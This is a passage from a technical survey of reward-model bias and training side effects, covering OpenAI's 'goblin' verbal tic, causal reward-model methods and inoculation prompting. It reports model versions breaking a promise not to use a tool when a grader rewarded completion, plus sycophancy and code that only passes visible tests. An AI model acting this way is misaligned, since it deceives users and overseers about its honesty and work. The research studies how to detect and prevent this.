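A model can also learn to satisfy an automated grader instead of the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities. The reinforcement learning was not preference training, and these versions had received no safety training.

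The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. Comparing the copies' code showed whether they followed the grader or the users. They often followed the grader, and this tendency grew during reinforcement learning.

In a test of honesty, the grader's criteria conflicted with what OpenAI's leadership wanted, rather than with what users wanted. The model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

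## Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

Later OpenAI models developed a much milder problem than the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. They increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional ChatGPT personality and explains how it reached users who had never chosen that personality.

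### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. The words may still have been rare, but OpenAI has not published how common they were before the increase.

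Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the word was especially common in conversations with users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for that personality instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

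Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

Something other than training could have caused this gap. The prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than other users do. But the clustering gave OpenAI a reason to examine how it had trained the personality.

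### Comparing answers to the same task

With help from its coding agent Codex, OpenAI examined answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. It compared how the reward signals had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

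Comparing answers to the same task controls for differences between tasks. A request for a fantasy story produces more goblins than a question about tax, for example, and the reward might favour stories for other reasons. But answers to the same task can still differ in style. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A counterfactual pair would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style, for example by changing "a little goblin in your code" to "a little bug in your code" and scoring both versions. Other researchers have audited reward models for bold text and jargon in this way, but OpenAI describes no such test here.

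The words would spread in either case, because reinforcement learning makes a whole answer more likely, including the parts that did not contribute to the reward. The difference matters more for the remedy, because if the reward favoured whimsy in general, penalising the word "goblin" would leave many other whimsical phrases for training to reinforce.

OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the reward had no tendency to favour these words and each dataset were like a coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time. This is reasonably strong evidence that the reward favoured the words, though somewhat weaker because OpenAI picked out this reward after looking at several. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance.

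Whether the creatures count as a spurious feature depends on the user. Someone who selected the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and may have wanted something like a goblin metaphor. Such a metaphor adds nothing for someone who chose no personality and wants help with a spreadsheet.

### Spread to prompts without the personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to conversations with the Nerdy prompt. It then tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, both with and without that prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the share of answers mentioning a goblin rose from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

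The log-linear policy from the hotel experiment shows how this can happen. Adding θ to a feature's weight multiplies the odds of answers with that feature by e^θ. If the policy has a feature for "mentions a goblin" but none for "mentions a goblin when the prompt is Nerdy", training on Nerdy conversations multiplies the odds of a goblin by the same factor in every conversation. A large language model can also represent the narrower feature, but OpenAI used the Nerdy reward only to score answers to Nerdy prompts, so the reward did not favour the narrower feature over the broader one.

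Equal relative growth also leaves the ratio between the two settings unchanged. If ChatGPT's released models followed the same pattern, most of the 78-fold gap must have existed before the reward took effect, perhaps because of the prompt's wording. The clustering led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward, but the gap does not measure how much that reward contributed.

A reward that applied to all conversations could also have raised both rates together. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version mentions creatures in ordinary conversations. OpenAI reports no such test and says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

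### Model answers reused as training data

The habit could also pass through training data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for SFT.
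5. SFT makes the model still more likely to produce the tic.

SFT copies habits at the rate found in its examples, so the fourth and fifth steps mainly preserve what reinforcement learning has added. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a tic, and a round of reinforcement learning triples the odds of the tic appearing. The share rises to 2.9%. If the developer trains the next model to imitate those answers, it starts at 2.9%, and its own reinforcement learning raises the share to 8.3%. Repeating the process brings the third generation to 21.4%. Without training on earlier models' answers, each generation would start at 1%. Real growth would be slower, since developers mix model-written answers with other material.

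Removing Nerdy conversations from the SFT data would not fully break this loop. Once the habit has transferred, answers to ordinary prompts also mention creatures more often, so training on them can pass on the habit even though they don't involve the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says that reusing such answers in preference data can also spread a tic. This would happen if the answers with creatures were usually the chosen ones, much as the chosen answers in Curci and colleagues' datasets had the verbal habits of a larger model.

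OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The variety of creatures suggests that the models had learned a kind of metaphor rather than one or two words. Training on these examples could have contributed to the habit, but OpenAI gives neither a count of them nor a comparison with a model trained without them, so it is unclear how much of the habit came from SFT and how much came directly from reinforcement learning.

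### GPT-5.5 and the remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped. The usage figures alone were reason to expect some drop, because total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if conversations that would have used Nerdy mentioned goblins only as often as all the others.

Retiring a personality removes a prompt that triggers the habit, but it does not change the model or its successor's training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This increase is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality prompt.

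For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. It published no results from a model trained after both changes, so their effect is unknown. The filter also has to distinguish irrelevant mentions of creatures from real answers about folklore or frogs, and a model that has learned to use whimsical metaphors in general might mention creatures the filter doesn't cover.

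OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The model needed a quicker fix, so the company added an instruction against them to the standing prompt. Roth, in *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins*, reports that Wired revealed the instruction before OpenAI explained it. It told the model to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other animals. Such an instruction can hide the habit wherever a developer includes it, but the model keeps the tendency. OpenAI gave no figures for the instruction's effect, but it published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, which would let anyone measure it.

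### Measuring the pressure behind a trait

OpenAI found the cause by following up a suspicious word and using a simple comparison of answers. Seven months later, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a formal framework intended to be more systematic. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Developers could then change the pressure responsible for an unwanted trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

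Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study the same question and derive a formula for how a trait's frequency changes. Let s be 1 if an answer mentions a creature and 0 if it does not, so that the average of s is the share of answers with creatures. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Taking all averages over the answers of the model before the update, the new share is the average of ω·s, and the average of ω is 1. Therefore

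change in share = average of ω·s − (average of ω) · (average of s) = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the update favours answers with the trait. If 2% of answers mention a creature and the update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average, the covariance is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, and the share rises to 3%.

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same, such as activity inside the model, but that term is zero for words in a text. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes its frequency in this way even though the reward does not explicitly target it.

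The formula holds for any update, whatever caused it, so identifying the cause takes another step. Under the RLHF formula for the best policy, a small update makes ω roughly 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt and η is the size of the step. If the reward is a sum of several signals r₁, r₂ and so on, the change for that prompt splits into one part for each:

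change in share ≈ η · [Cov(r₁, s) + Cov(r₂, s) + …]

When a share p of the answers has the trait, each covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. Suppose p is 2%, a personality reward gives creature answers 0.5 points more than the others, and a second reward gives them 0.1 points less. The covariances are then 0.0098 and −0.0020. With η at 0.1, one step raises the share from 2% to only about 2.08%, but 100 steps raise it to about 53% if the reward differences stay the same.

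OpenAI's audit gives the direction of this difference for the Nerdy reward in most datasets, but not its size. Without the size, nobody outside the company can calculate how quickly the reward would have made mentions of the creatures more common, or whether the difference was large enough to explain the whole increase.

The split into separate rewards works only for prompts on which the rewards were used, so it doesn't capture transfer to other prompts. But a developer can measure ω directly on those other prompts by calculating the probability of the same answers before and after an update. The covariance over ordinary conversations would then show how much each update spread the habit beyond Nerdy. To attribute that spread to the Nerdy reward, the developer would also have to repeat the update without that reward.

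Soubki and colleagues tested the covariance formula on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they trained with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person. The suggestion was correct for 10% to 90% of the training questions, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

The researchers measured how strongly the model followed wrong suggestions by showing it 512 test questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They compared how often it chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested that option and when the prompt suggested another. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a weak model could get at least twice as much reward by copying the training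 suggestions. The change predicted by summing the covariances closely matched the change measured directly, with three runs for each setting.

This experiment had one reward and one kind of prompt, so it did not test how to separate the effects of several rewards or trace a habit into other contexts. The researchers also had to choose the trait in advance. But they also applied the formula to internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, and a similar search might find habits that nobody has thought to name.

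Rare habits are hard to catch early by sampling. If one answer in 5,000 mentions a goblin, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no goblins about 82% of the time. The estimated covariance will then be zero, even if training is already making goblin mentions more common.

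## Reward models built to ignore non-causal features

Most corrections for length, style and sycophancy address one known bias, by changing the training pairs or adjusting the finished reward. Some researchers instead try to build a reward model that responds only to what makes an answer better. They aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning an answer's score stays the same when only a spurious feature changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduced this condition to formalize tests that alter an irrelevant part of the input and check whether the prediction changes.

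*DynaCF* (2026) applies such a test to reward models by rewriting the chosen answer of a pair to neutralize its formatting, padding or stock phrases while keeping the content. It then measures how much the chosen answer's score lead over the rejected one changes, and whether the lead turns negative. A pair without a valid rewrite gets a sensitivity of zero, the same as a pair whose lead doesn't change, so the results depend on how many answers can be rewritten well.

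### Why preference data can hide the cause

Suppose that careful writers produce answers that are both longer and better in content. Two causal diagrams, with arrows running from cause to effect, could then lie behind the same preference data:

- Raters judge content: length ← writer's care → content → label
- Raters judge length: content ← writer's care → length → label

In both cases, longer answers win more often, and so do answers with better content. If length and quality always go together, as length and correctness did in the toy dataset, more data will not show which diagram is correct. To find out, a researcher could intervene by padding some answers without changing their content and see whether the raters' choices change.

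Raters may also respond to both features. Wang and colleagues allow for this with an arrow directly from the spurious feature to the label. Length is then a cause of the label, even though it does not help the user. Finding out what caused the labels would not remove this bias, because someone still has to decide which causes should count.

### A penalty for differences between groups

Wang and colleagues choose a spurious feature in advance, such as length, and sort the training answers into groups by its value. They reason that a reward that ignored length would have the same distribution for short and long answers, so they penalize the reward model when its outputs differ between groups.

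They measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD(P, Q) = largest value of (average of g under P − average of g under Q)²

The search for the largest value runs over a family of functions g, so the measure can detect differences in spread as well as in the average. The loss for the reward model is

loss = −average of log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ · sum of MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′) over all pairs of groups

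where Pₘ is the distribution of rewards in group m and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's text applies the penalty to the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, whereas its printed loss applies it to the reward, as here. The version in the text is stricter, because groups with identical representations must have identical rewards, but the reverse is not true.

Equal distributions are only an indirect sign of counterfactual invariance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and in some data they are incompatible with it. Suppose that short answers have a quality of 0 or 1, equally often, and that long answers have a quality of 1 or 2, equally often, because they contain more information. A reward equal to quality is counterfactually invariant, since padding an answer would not change the reward. But its distribution differs between short and long answers, so the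 penalty discourages it. Subtracting 1 point from every long answer makes the distributions equal but biases the reward against length, because a long answer then scores a point less than a short one of the same quality.

Wang and colleagues also tried applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. This version doesn't penalize the reward model for scoring chosen answers higher when they are also longer on average. The choice of version should depend on how the dataset's features and labels arose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* warns that a method designed for one causal structure may fail when applied to another.

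### What the group penalty changed

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each of these reward models, then tested the resulting policies. For sycophancy, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the chosen answer of 80% of the pairs and in the rejected answer of the other 20%. They sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of the prompts. The overall penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the separate penalties to 19.8%.

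That measure may exaggerate the improvement. If the policy used the phrase equally often on every prompt, a result of 19.8% would mean that about 97% of its answers still contained it, because the chance of all 50 answers containing it would be 0.97^50, or about 20%. The true rate is probably lower, since it surely varies between prompts, but the paper doesn't report it. One sentence in the paper suggests that the researchers instead counted prompts with the phrase in any of the answers, which would make the result much stronger. The prompts also don't test harmful agreement, because the user in the template always suggests the correct answer.

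For length, the researchers trained many policies with different settings and compared them with the SFT model. Policies trained with either version of the penalty generally had higher win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. This shows that the penalty affects length, but not that it corrects for length by the right amount.

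In a third test, the model classified reviews as positive or negative. The researchers filtered the training data so that every positive review involved one concept, such as food. The table shows accuracy in percent on reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset. The number in parentheses is the average size of the bias, or how far the concept itself pushes the model towards one answer.

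| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Overall penalty | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 (13.9) | 97.7 (3.8) | 98.6 (0.6) |
| IMDB | 73.9 (18.2) | 88.0 (11.7) | 57.6 (6.2) |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 (9.9) | 65.3 (2.3) | 82.4 (1.8) |

Both versions reduced the bias on all three datasets, but their effects on accuracy varied widely. On the IMDB film reviews, the separate penalties produced the lowest bias but also the lowest accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is also unbiased, so a low bias score is only useful if the model remains accurate. The overall penalty did much better on IMDB but did not improve accuracy on the shoe reviews. A developer would have to test both versions on each new dataset.

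The last test used 60 sets of demographic terms as the groups and measured how strongly age, race and gender affected the policy's decisions about hypothetical people. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with separate penalties and 0.058 with the overall penalty, while win rates on general prompts hardly changed. For some of the test's questions, it can be hard to say whether a feature is spurious. For example, age may be medically relevant to whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant.

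### Splitting the representation

The group penalty requires developers to name the spurious feature and measure it in every training answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to remove this requirement. Their method, CausalRM, separates the information in an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part, as follows:

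1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder converts h into two shorter lists, a causal one with 128 numbers and a non-causal one with 512.
3. The reward is a weighted sum of the causal numbers only.
4. A decoder tries to reconstruct h from both lists, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
5. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to work out from the non-causal list which answer the rater chose.

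The adversary learns to predict the choice as well as it can. When its training signal reaches the encoder, the method reverses the sign, so the encoder learns to make the non-causal list useless for this prediction. The encoder also adds random noise to both lists and pays a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for the information that survives the noise. Yang and colleagues used the loss

preference loss + 0.001 · (KL of causal list + KL of non-causal list) + 0.001 · reconstruction error − 0.05 · adversary's loss

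All parts of the model minimize this loss except the adversary, which minimizes its own.

This loss trains the encoder to sort information by whether it predicts the label, without any reference to causes, and a spurious feature predicts the label by definition. If length correlates with being chosen, the preference loss pulls length into the causal list, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal one. Only the penalty on information counteracts this, by making the encoder drop cues that add too little to the predictions. If raters reward flattery, flattery helps predict their choices and should also end up in the causal list.

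Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered. Their proof requires data from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently but the causal list has the same distribution. The training loss doesn't compare environments or enforce that shared distribution, so the theorem does not show that CausalRM finds the causal factors. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a related proof that, under its assumptions about how the data arise, the non-spurious factors can be identified with or without a measurable stand-in for the spurious ones.

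### CausalRM's tests on length and a stock phrase

Despite these doubts, CausalRM did well in its tests. To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and calculated the average reward in each group. They report the standard deviation of these averages, which would be zero if reward did not vary with length. The ordinary reward models gave longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual bias.

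In the sycophancy experiment, 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, drawn from Anthropic's dialogue data, had the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" added to them. In the test data, 30% of both chosen and rejected answers had the phrase, so it no longer indicated which answer was better. The table includes InfoRM, which uses a single list of numbers and penalizes the information it holds, and ODIN, which scores length and quality separately. The accuracy columns show results on the test data with the added phrase.

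| Reward model | Variation with length | Accuracy, same dataset | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 0.14 | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Group penalty (MMD) | 0.09 | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.6% | 61.2% |

On the same dataset, training on data with the phrase lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 1.7 points and the ordinary model's by 11.4, compared with training on data without it. InfoRM lost 4.0 points, so limiting how much information the reward can use apparently provided most of the protection. The split into two lists added a smaller improvement. When Yang and colleagues kept the split but removed both penalties on information, accuracy fell to 46.0%, below chance.

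The split seems to matter more for length, where removing either the split or the adversary raised the variation from 0.03 to 0.13 or 0.14. But this test compares solutions to different problems, and a correction for length can work across prompts yet fail among answers to the same prompt. The sycophancy test is also narrow, because its stock opening doesn't agree with anything the user believes.

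A better test of causal sensitivity used counterfactual pairs of mathematics solutions that differed only in the final answer, a feature that clearly matters to the user. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's reward in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 65.0%. The reverse edit raised the reward in 86.6% and 63.7% of cases, respectively. CausalRM's reward still moved in the wrong direction, or did not change, about one time in seven.

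### Listing the shortcuts or listing the causes

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, return to naming the spurious features but handle several at once. Their method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules. GPT-4o scores the answers for sycophancy and other qualities that are harder to count. The loss is

−average of log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − λ₁K) + λ₂ · sum of (correlation between reward and feature j)²

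K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the two answers have similar shortcut features. Subtracting it gives more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart by those features. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. When the reward model scores both answers equally, K can raise a pair's weight from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The penalty on correlations therefore probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

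PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model based on a Llama 3 model of the same size. On RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in content and style, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But it was right on only 46.9% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which style works against the better answer. That is slightly worse than guessing, and several models without PRISM's penalties did better, including one at 53.0%. *SteerRM* notes that many reward models perform near chance on these comparisons. Removing the overall correlation with a few measured shortcuts evidently did not stop style from deciding difficult cases.

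Crome, the method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), needs a list of causal features but not of spurious ones. A language model writes the list, then makes answers better or worse on one listed feature at a time. For example, it might add a factual error to a good explanation of why the sky is blue and label the original as the better answer.

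Such an edit may also change spurious features, as when a clearer answer becomes longer. Crome therefore pairs the two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model should not prefer the longer one. The loss for each pair is the average loss that would result from choosing the winner at random. This training may not carry over to relevant answers, because a flexible model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off topic.

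Srivastava and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal features and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes perfect rewrites and spurious features that do not change when a causal feature does. The second assumption fails in their own example, where changing a response's clarity also changes its length, so Crome needs the pairs labeled as ties.

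Crome raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. It also did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving edits, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments, though it had not trained on any of them. Replacing the Gemini model that wrote the lists and rewrites with a smaller open model reduced the gain but did not remove it, which is evidence that Crome does more than copy a strong model's judgement.

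### When preferences have a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask when preference data can show how raters would judge answers that they have never seen. They treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. The following assumptions are together sufficient:

- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the choice that this rater would make for this prompt and pair.
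- *Unconfoundedness*: no hidden factor affects both what raters see and what they prefer.
- *Latent sufficiency*: a limited set of features captures everything about the text that affects the rater's reward.
- *Latent positivity*: every combination of these features has some chance of appearing in the data.

Unconfoundedness fails when raters write their own prompts. A doctor may ask technical questions and also prefer answers full of medical terms. A reward model trained on the doctor's choices could wrongly learn that everyone who asks such questions wants technical language. Latent positivity is hard to satisfy when features rarely vary independently, such as completeness and brevity.

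Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the second problem on UltraFeedback, using its scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They calculated the labels with a fixed formula that gave instruction following three quarters of the weight, and varied the correlation between the two scores. They then tested the reward models on data where the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
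|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test would barely have revealed the problem. The third column is the most realistic because the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Both features are causal here, so a model can misjudge the weight of a good quality in the same way that it learns a spurious one. Enough data would in principle solve this problem, since every combination still had some chance of appearing.

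To study confounding, they used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some prompts test helpfulness and others harmlessness, and raters judge each kind by the matching standard. They trained reward models to predict choices under either standard, then tested them with the standards swapped. All three designs were less than 55% accurate on the swapped cases when prompt type and standard had always matched in training. Mixing the standards in training helped all three. An adversary similar to CausalRM's also helped, but not enough to make up for missing combinations.

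None of the four methods deals with confounding between raters and prompts. Yang and colleagues trained their dialogue models on this same Anthropic dataset, which Wang and colleagues also used. CausalRM's mathematics data avoid the problem because the labels come from checking answers, but a program could do that checking without a reward model.

Crome comes closest to meeting latent positivity because it supplies missing combinations of features, to the extent that a language model can change one quality without changing the others. It still depends on a reasonably complete list of causal qualities. The penalties in PRISM and in Wang and colleagues' method do not supply the missing combinations. The planted-phrase experiments meet latent positivity by design, since the phrase appeared in 20% of the rejected answers, but real data may contain far fewer exceptions to a spurious correlation.

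Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments may allow weaker conditions. They recommend that developers deliberately vary chosen features when collecting preferences, instead of relying on the comparisons users happen to produce. Even with data that met every condition, developers would learn only what raters would choose, which may differ from what serves the user.

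### Ranking accuracy and the trained policy

In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, InfoRM ranked answers almost as well as the ordinary reward model but trained a much worse policy. It ranked 66.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary model. After PPO, the policy trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% of the problems, while the policy trained with the ordinary model solved 67.8%. The InfoRM policy had often stopped giving a final answer in the required format. The CausalRM policy solved 74.0%, ahead of the best alternative at 72.5%. This is the best evidence for CausalRM, because whether a mathematics answer is correct does not depend on a judge's taste.

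In dialogue, judges preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1%; the rest were ties. Two other judge models also favoured the CausalRM policy. But the researchers measured sensitivity to length and the stock phrase only in the reward models, so it is unknown whether the policy used the phrase less often. Wang and colleagues measured the planted phrase in their policy's answers, which makes their test more relevant to users, though its measure is crude.

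Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on ranking and on choosing among several answers. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9%. The team did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which could expose weaknesses in the reward model that choosing among 32 answers does not. Ye and colleagues tested PRISM by using it to choose among eight answers and by using its rankings for DPO. Both methods led to higher win rates with moderate answer lengths.

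Ranking benchmarks can also contain shortcuts, which are surface features that predict which answer is correct. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for them in RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark used for PRISM and Crome. Length and formatting were the main predictors in one part of the benchmark, and in the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. If the original benchmark has similar patterns, some of PRISM's and Crome's gains on it could come from a different shortcut.

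Most of the direct tests of invariance also use biases that the researchers chose beforehand. Automated searches could find less obvious ones. One such search, by He and colleagues, used only 50 pairs of answers to identify six possible biases in one reward model, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

Correcting for statements of uncertainty can also remove useful information. A well-founded probability can help a patient choose between treatments, even though a made-up one only lends an answer false precision. Lamparth and colleagues observe that existing corrections usually act on a whole feature instead of separating out its informative part. PRISM may remove more useful information, because the features it extracts include GPT-4o's scores for creativity and helpfulness. If training penalizes these in the same way as length, it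 discourages the reward model from giving higher scores to helpful answers.

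## Inoculation prompting: asking for the shortcut during training

A better reward model can't remove a shortcut from example answers, because SFT trains the model to imitate those answers without scoring them. A developer could rewrite the answers, but this may be too expensive for a large dataset. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a cheaper method that changes the prompts and keeps the answers as they are.

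### Tying the behaviour to an instruction

The developer edits every training prompt to request the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and removes the request when people use the model. In one experiment, the training answers were Python programs that only returned the value a visible test expected. The researchers added a sentence such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to each prompt. They expected the model to associate cheating with that request rather than cheat by default.

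One proposed explanation for why inoculation prompting works is that an instruction that already makes the model cheat leaves the model less to learn in training. This is consistent with how SFT works, since the loss on a cheating answer is already small when the instruction has given that answer a high probability.

A simple model shows where the learning goes. Suppose that

log odds of cheating = g + e · (1 if the prompt contains the instruction, otherwise 0)

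Here g is the general tendency to cheat and e is the effect of the instruction. Before training, the model cheats 2% of the time without the instruction. Training stops when the model cheats 98% of the time on the training prompts. If every training prompt contains the instruction, each training step changes g and e by the same amount, so half of the total change is in g.

| Instruction in training | Cheating with it before training | Cheating in use, without it |
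|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Irrelevant | 2% | 50% |
| Moderately effective | 50% | 12.5% |
| Very effective | 90% | 4.5% |

A real model can divide the change in many other ways, so only the direction of these figures matters. Instructions that elicit more cheating before training protect better, but even an irrelevant instruction protects a little, because the model ties part of what it learns to any text that is always present in training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found that this tying contributes to published results and can also weaken the traits developers want. Varying the wording of the instruction during training brought back the wanted trait in ordinary use, but also some of the unwanted one.

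The calculation applies only to SFT, the only method Wichers and colleagues tested. DPO compares the policy with a reference model given the same prompt, so the preferred response in every pair starts with a measured lead of zero over the rejected one, however strongly the instruction elicits the behaviour. In this simple model, an effective instruction would protect no better than an irrelevant one.

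### Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance

In the experiment closest to the other cases of spurious correlation, Wichers and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the categories it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. They filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, reviews mentioning ambiance had the lower ratings, so a model that relied on the category would do badly.

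The inoculation instruction described the pattern, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. Average accuracy ranged from roughly 50% to 70% across nine training instructions, including neutral and irrelevant ones. These figures are read from a bar chart that Wichers and colleagues published without printed values. Each average covers at least 10 training runs and gives every rating equal weight.

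A model trained on data without the correlation did best. The best inoculation instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, and the resulting model did much better than both the original model and one trained by ordinary SFT. It beat the original model despite learning from skewed data, probably because the reviews also taught it how to use the rating scale. The main alternative was to train normally and warn the model during use that ratings do not depend on category. This warning made only a small difference, and even the worst of the six inoculation instructions did substantially better.

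Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Stating the pattern as a fact worked better than ordering the model to give higher ratings. In a second version, food was the misleading feature, and the pattern was less obvious because the prompts did not list categories. Inoculation again did better than the alternatives.

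The training data contained no counterexamples to the pattern, so a developer could not have fixed the problem by giving them more weight. Tie training would have required new examples. Inoculation required only adding a sentence to the training prompts, but the developer had to know which shortcut to ask for.

### Arithmetic with a user who is always right

In the training data for the arithmetic experiment, a user proposed a greatest common divisor for two numbers and asked whether it was correct. The proposed answer was always correct, and each response praised the user, confirmed the result and then worked through the calculation. Because agreement was always right, the data did not distinguish between agreeing because the calculation supported the answer and agreeing because the user had proposed it.

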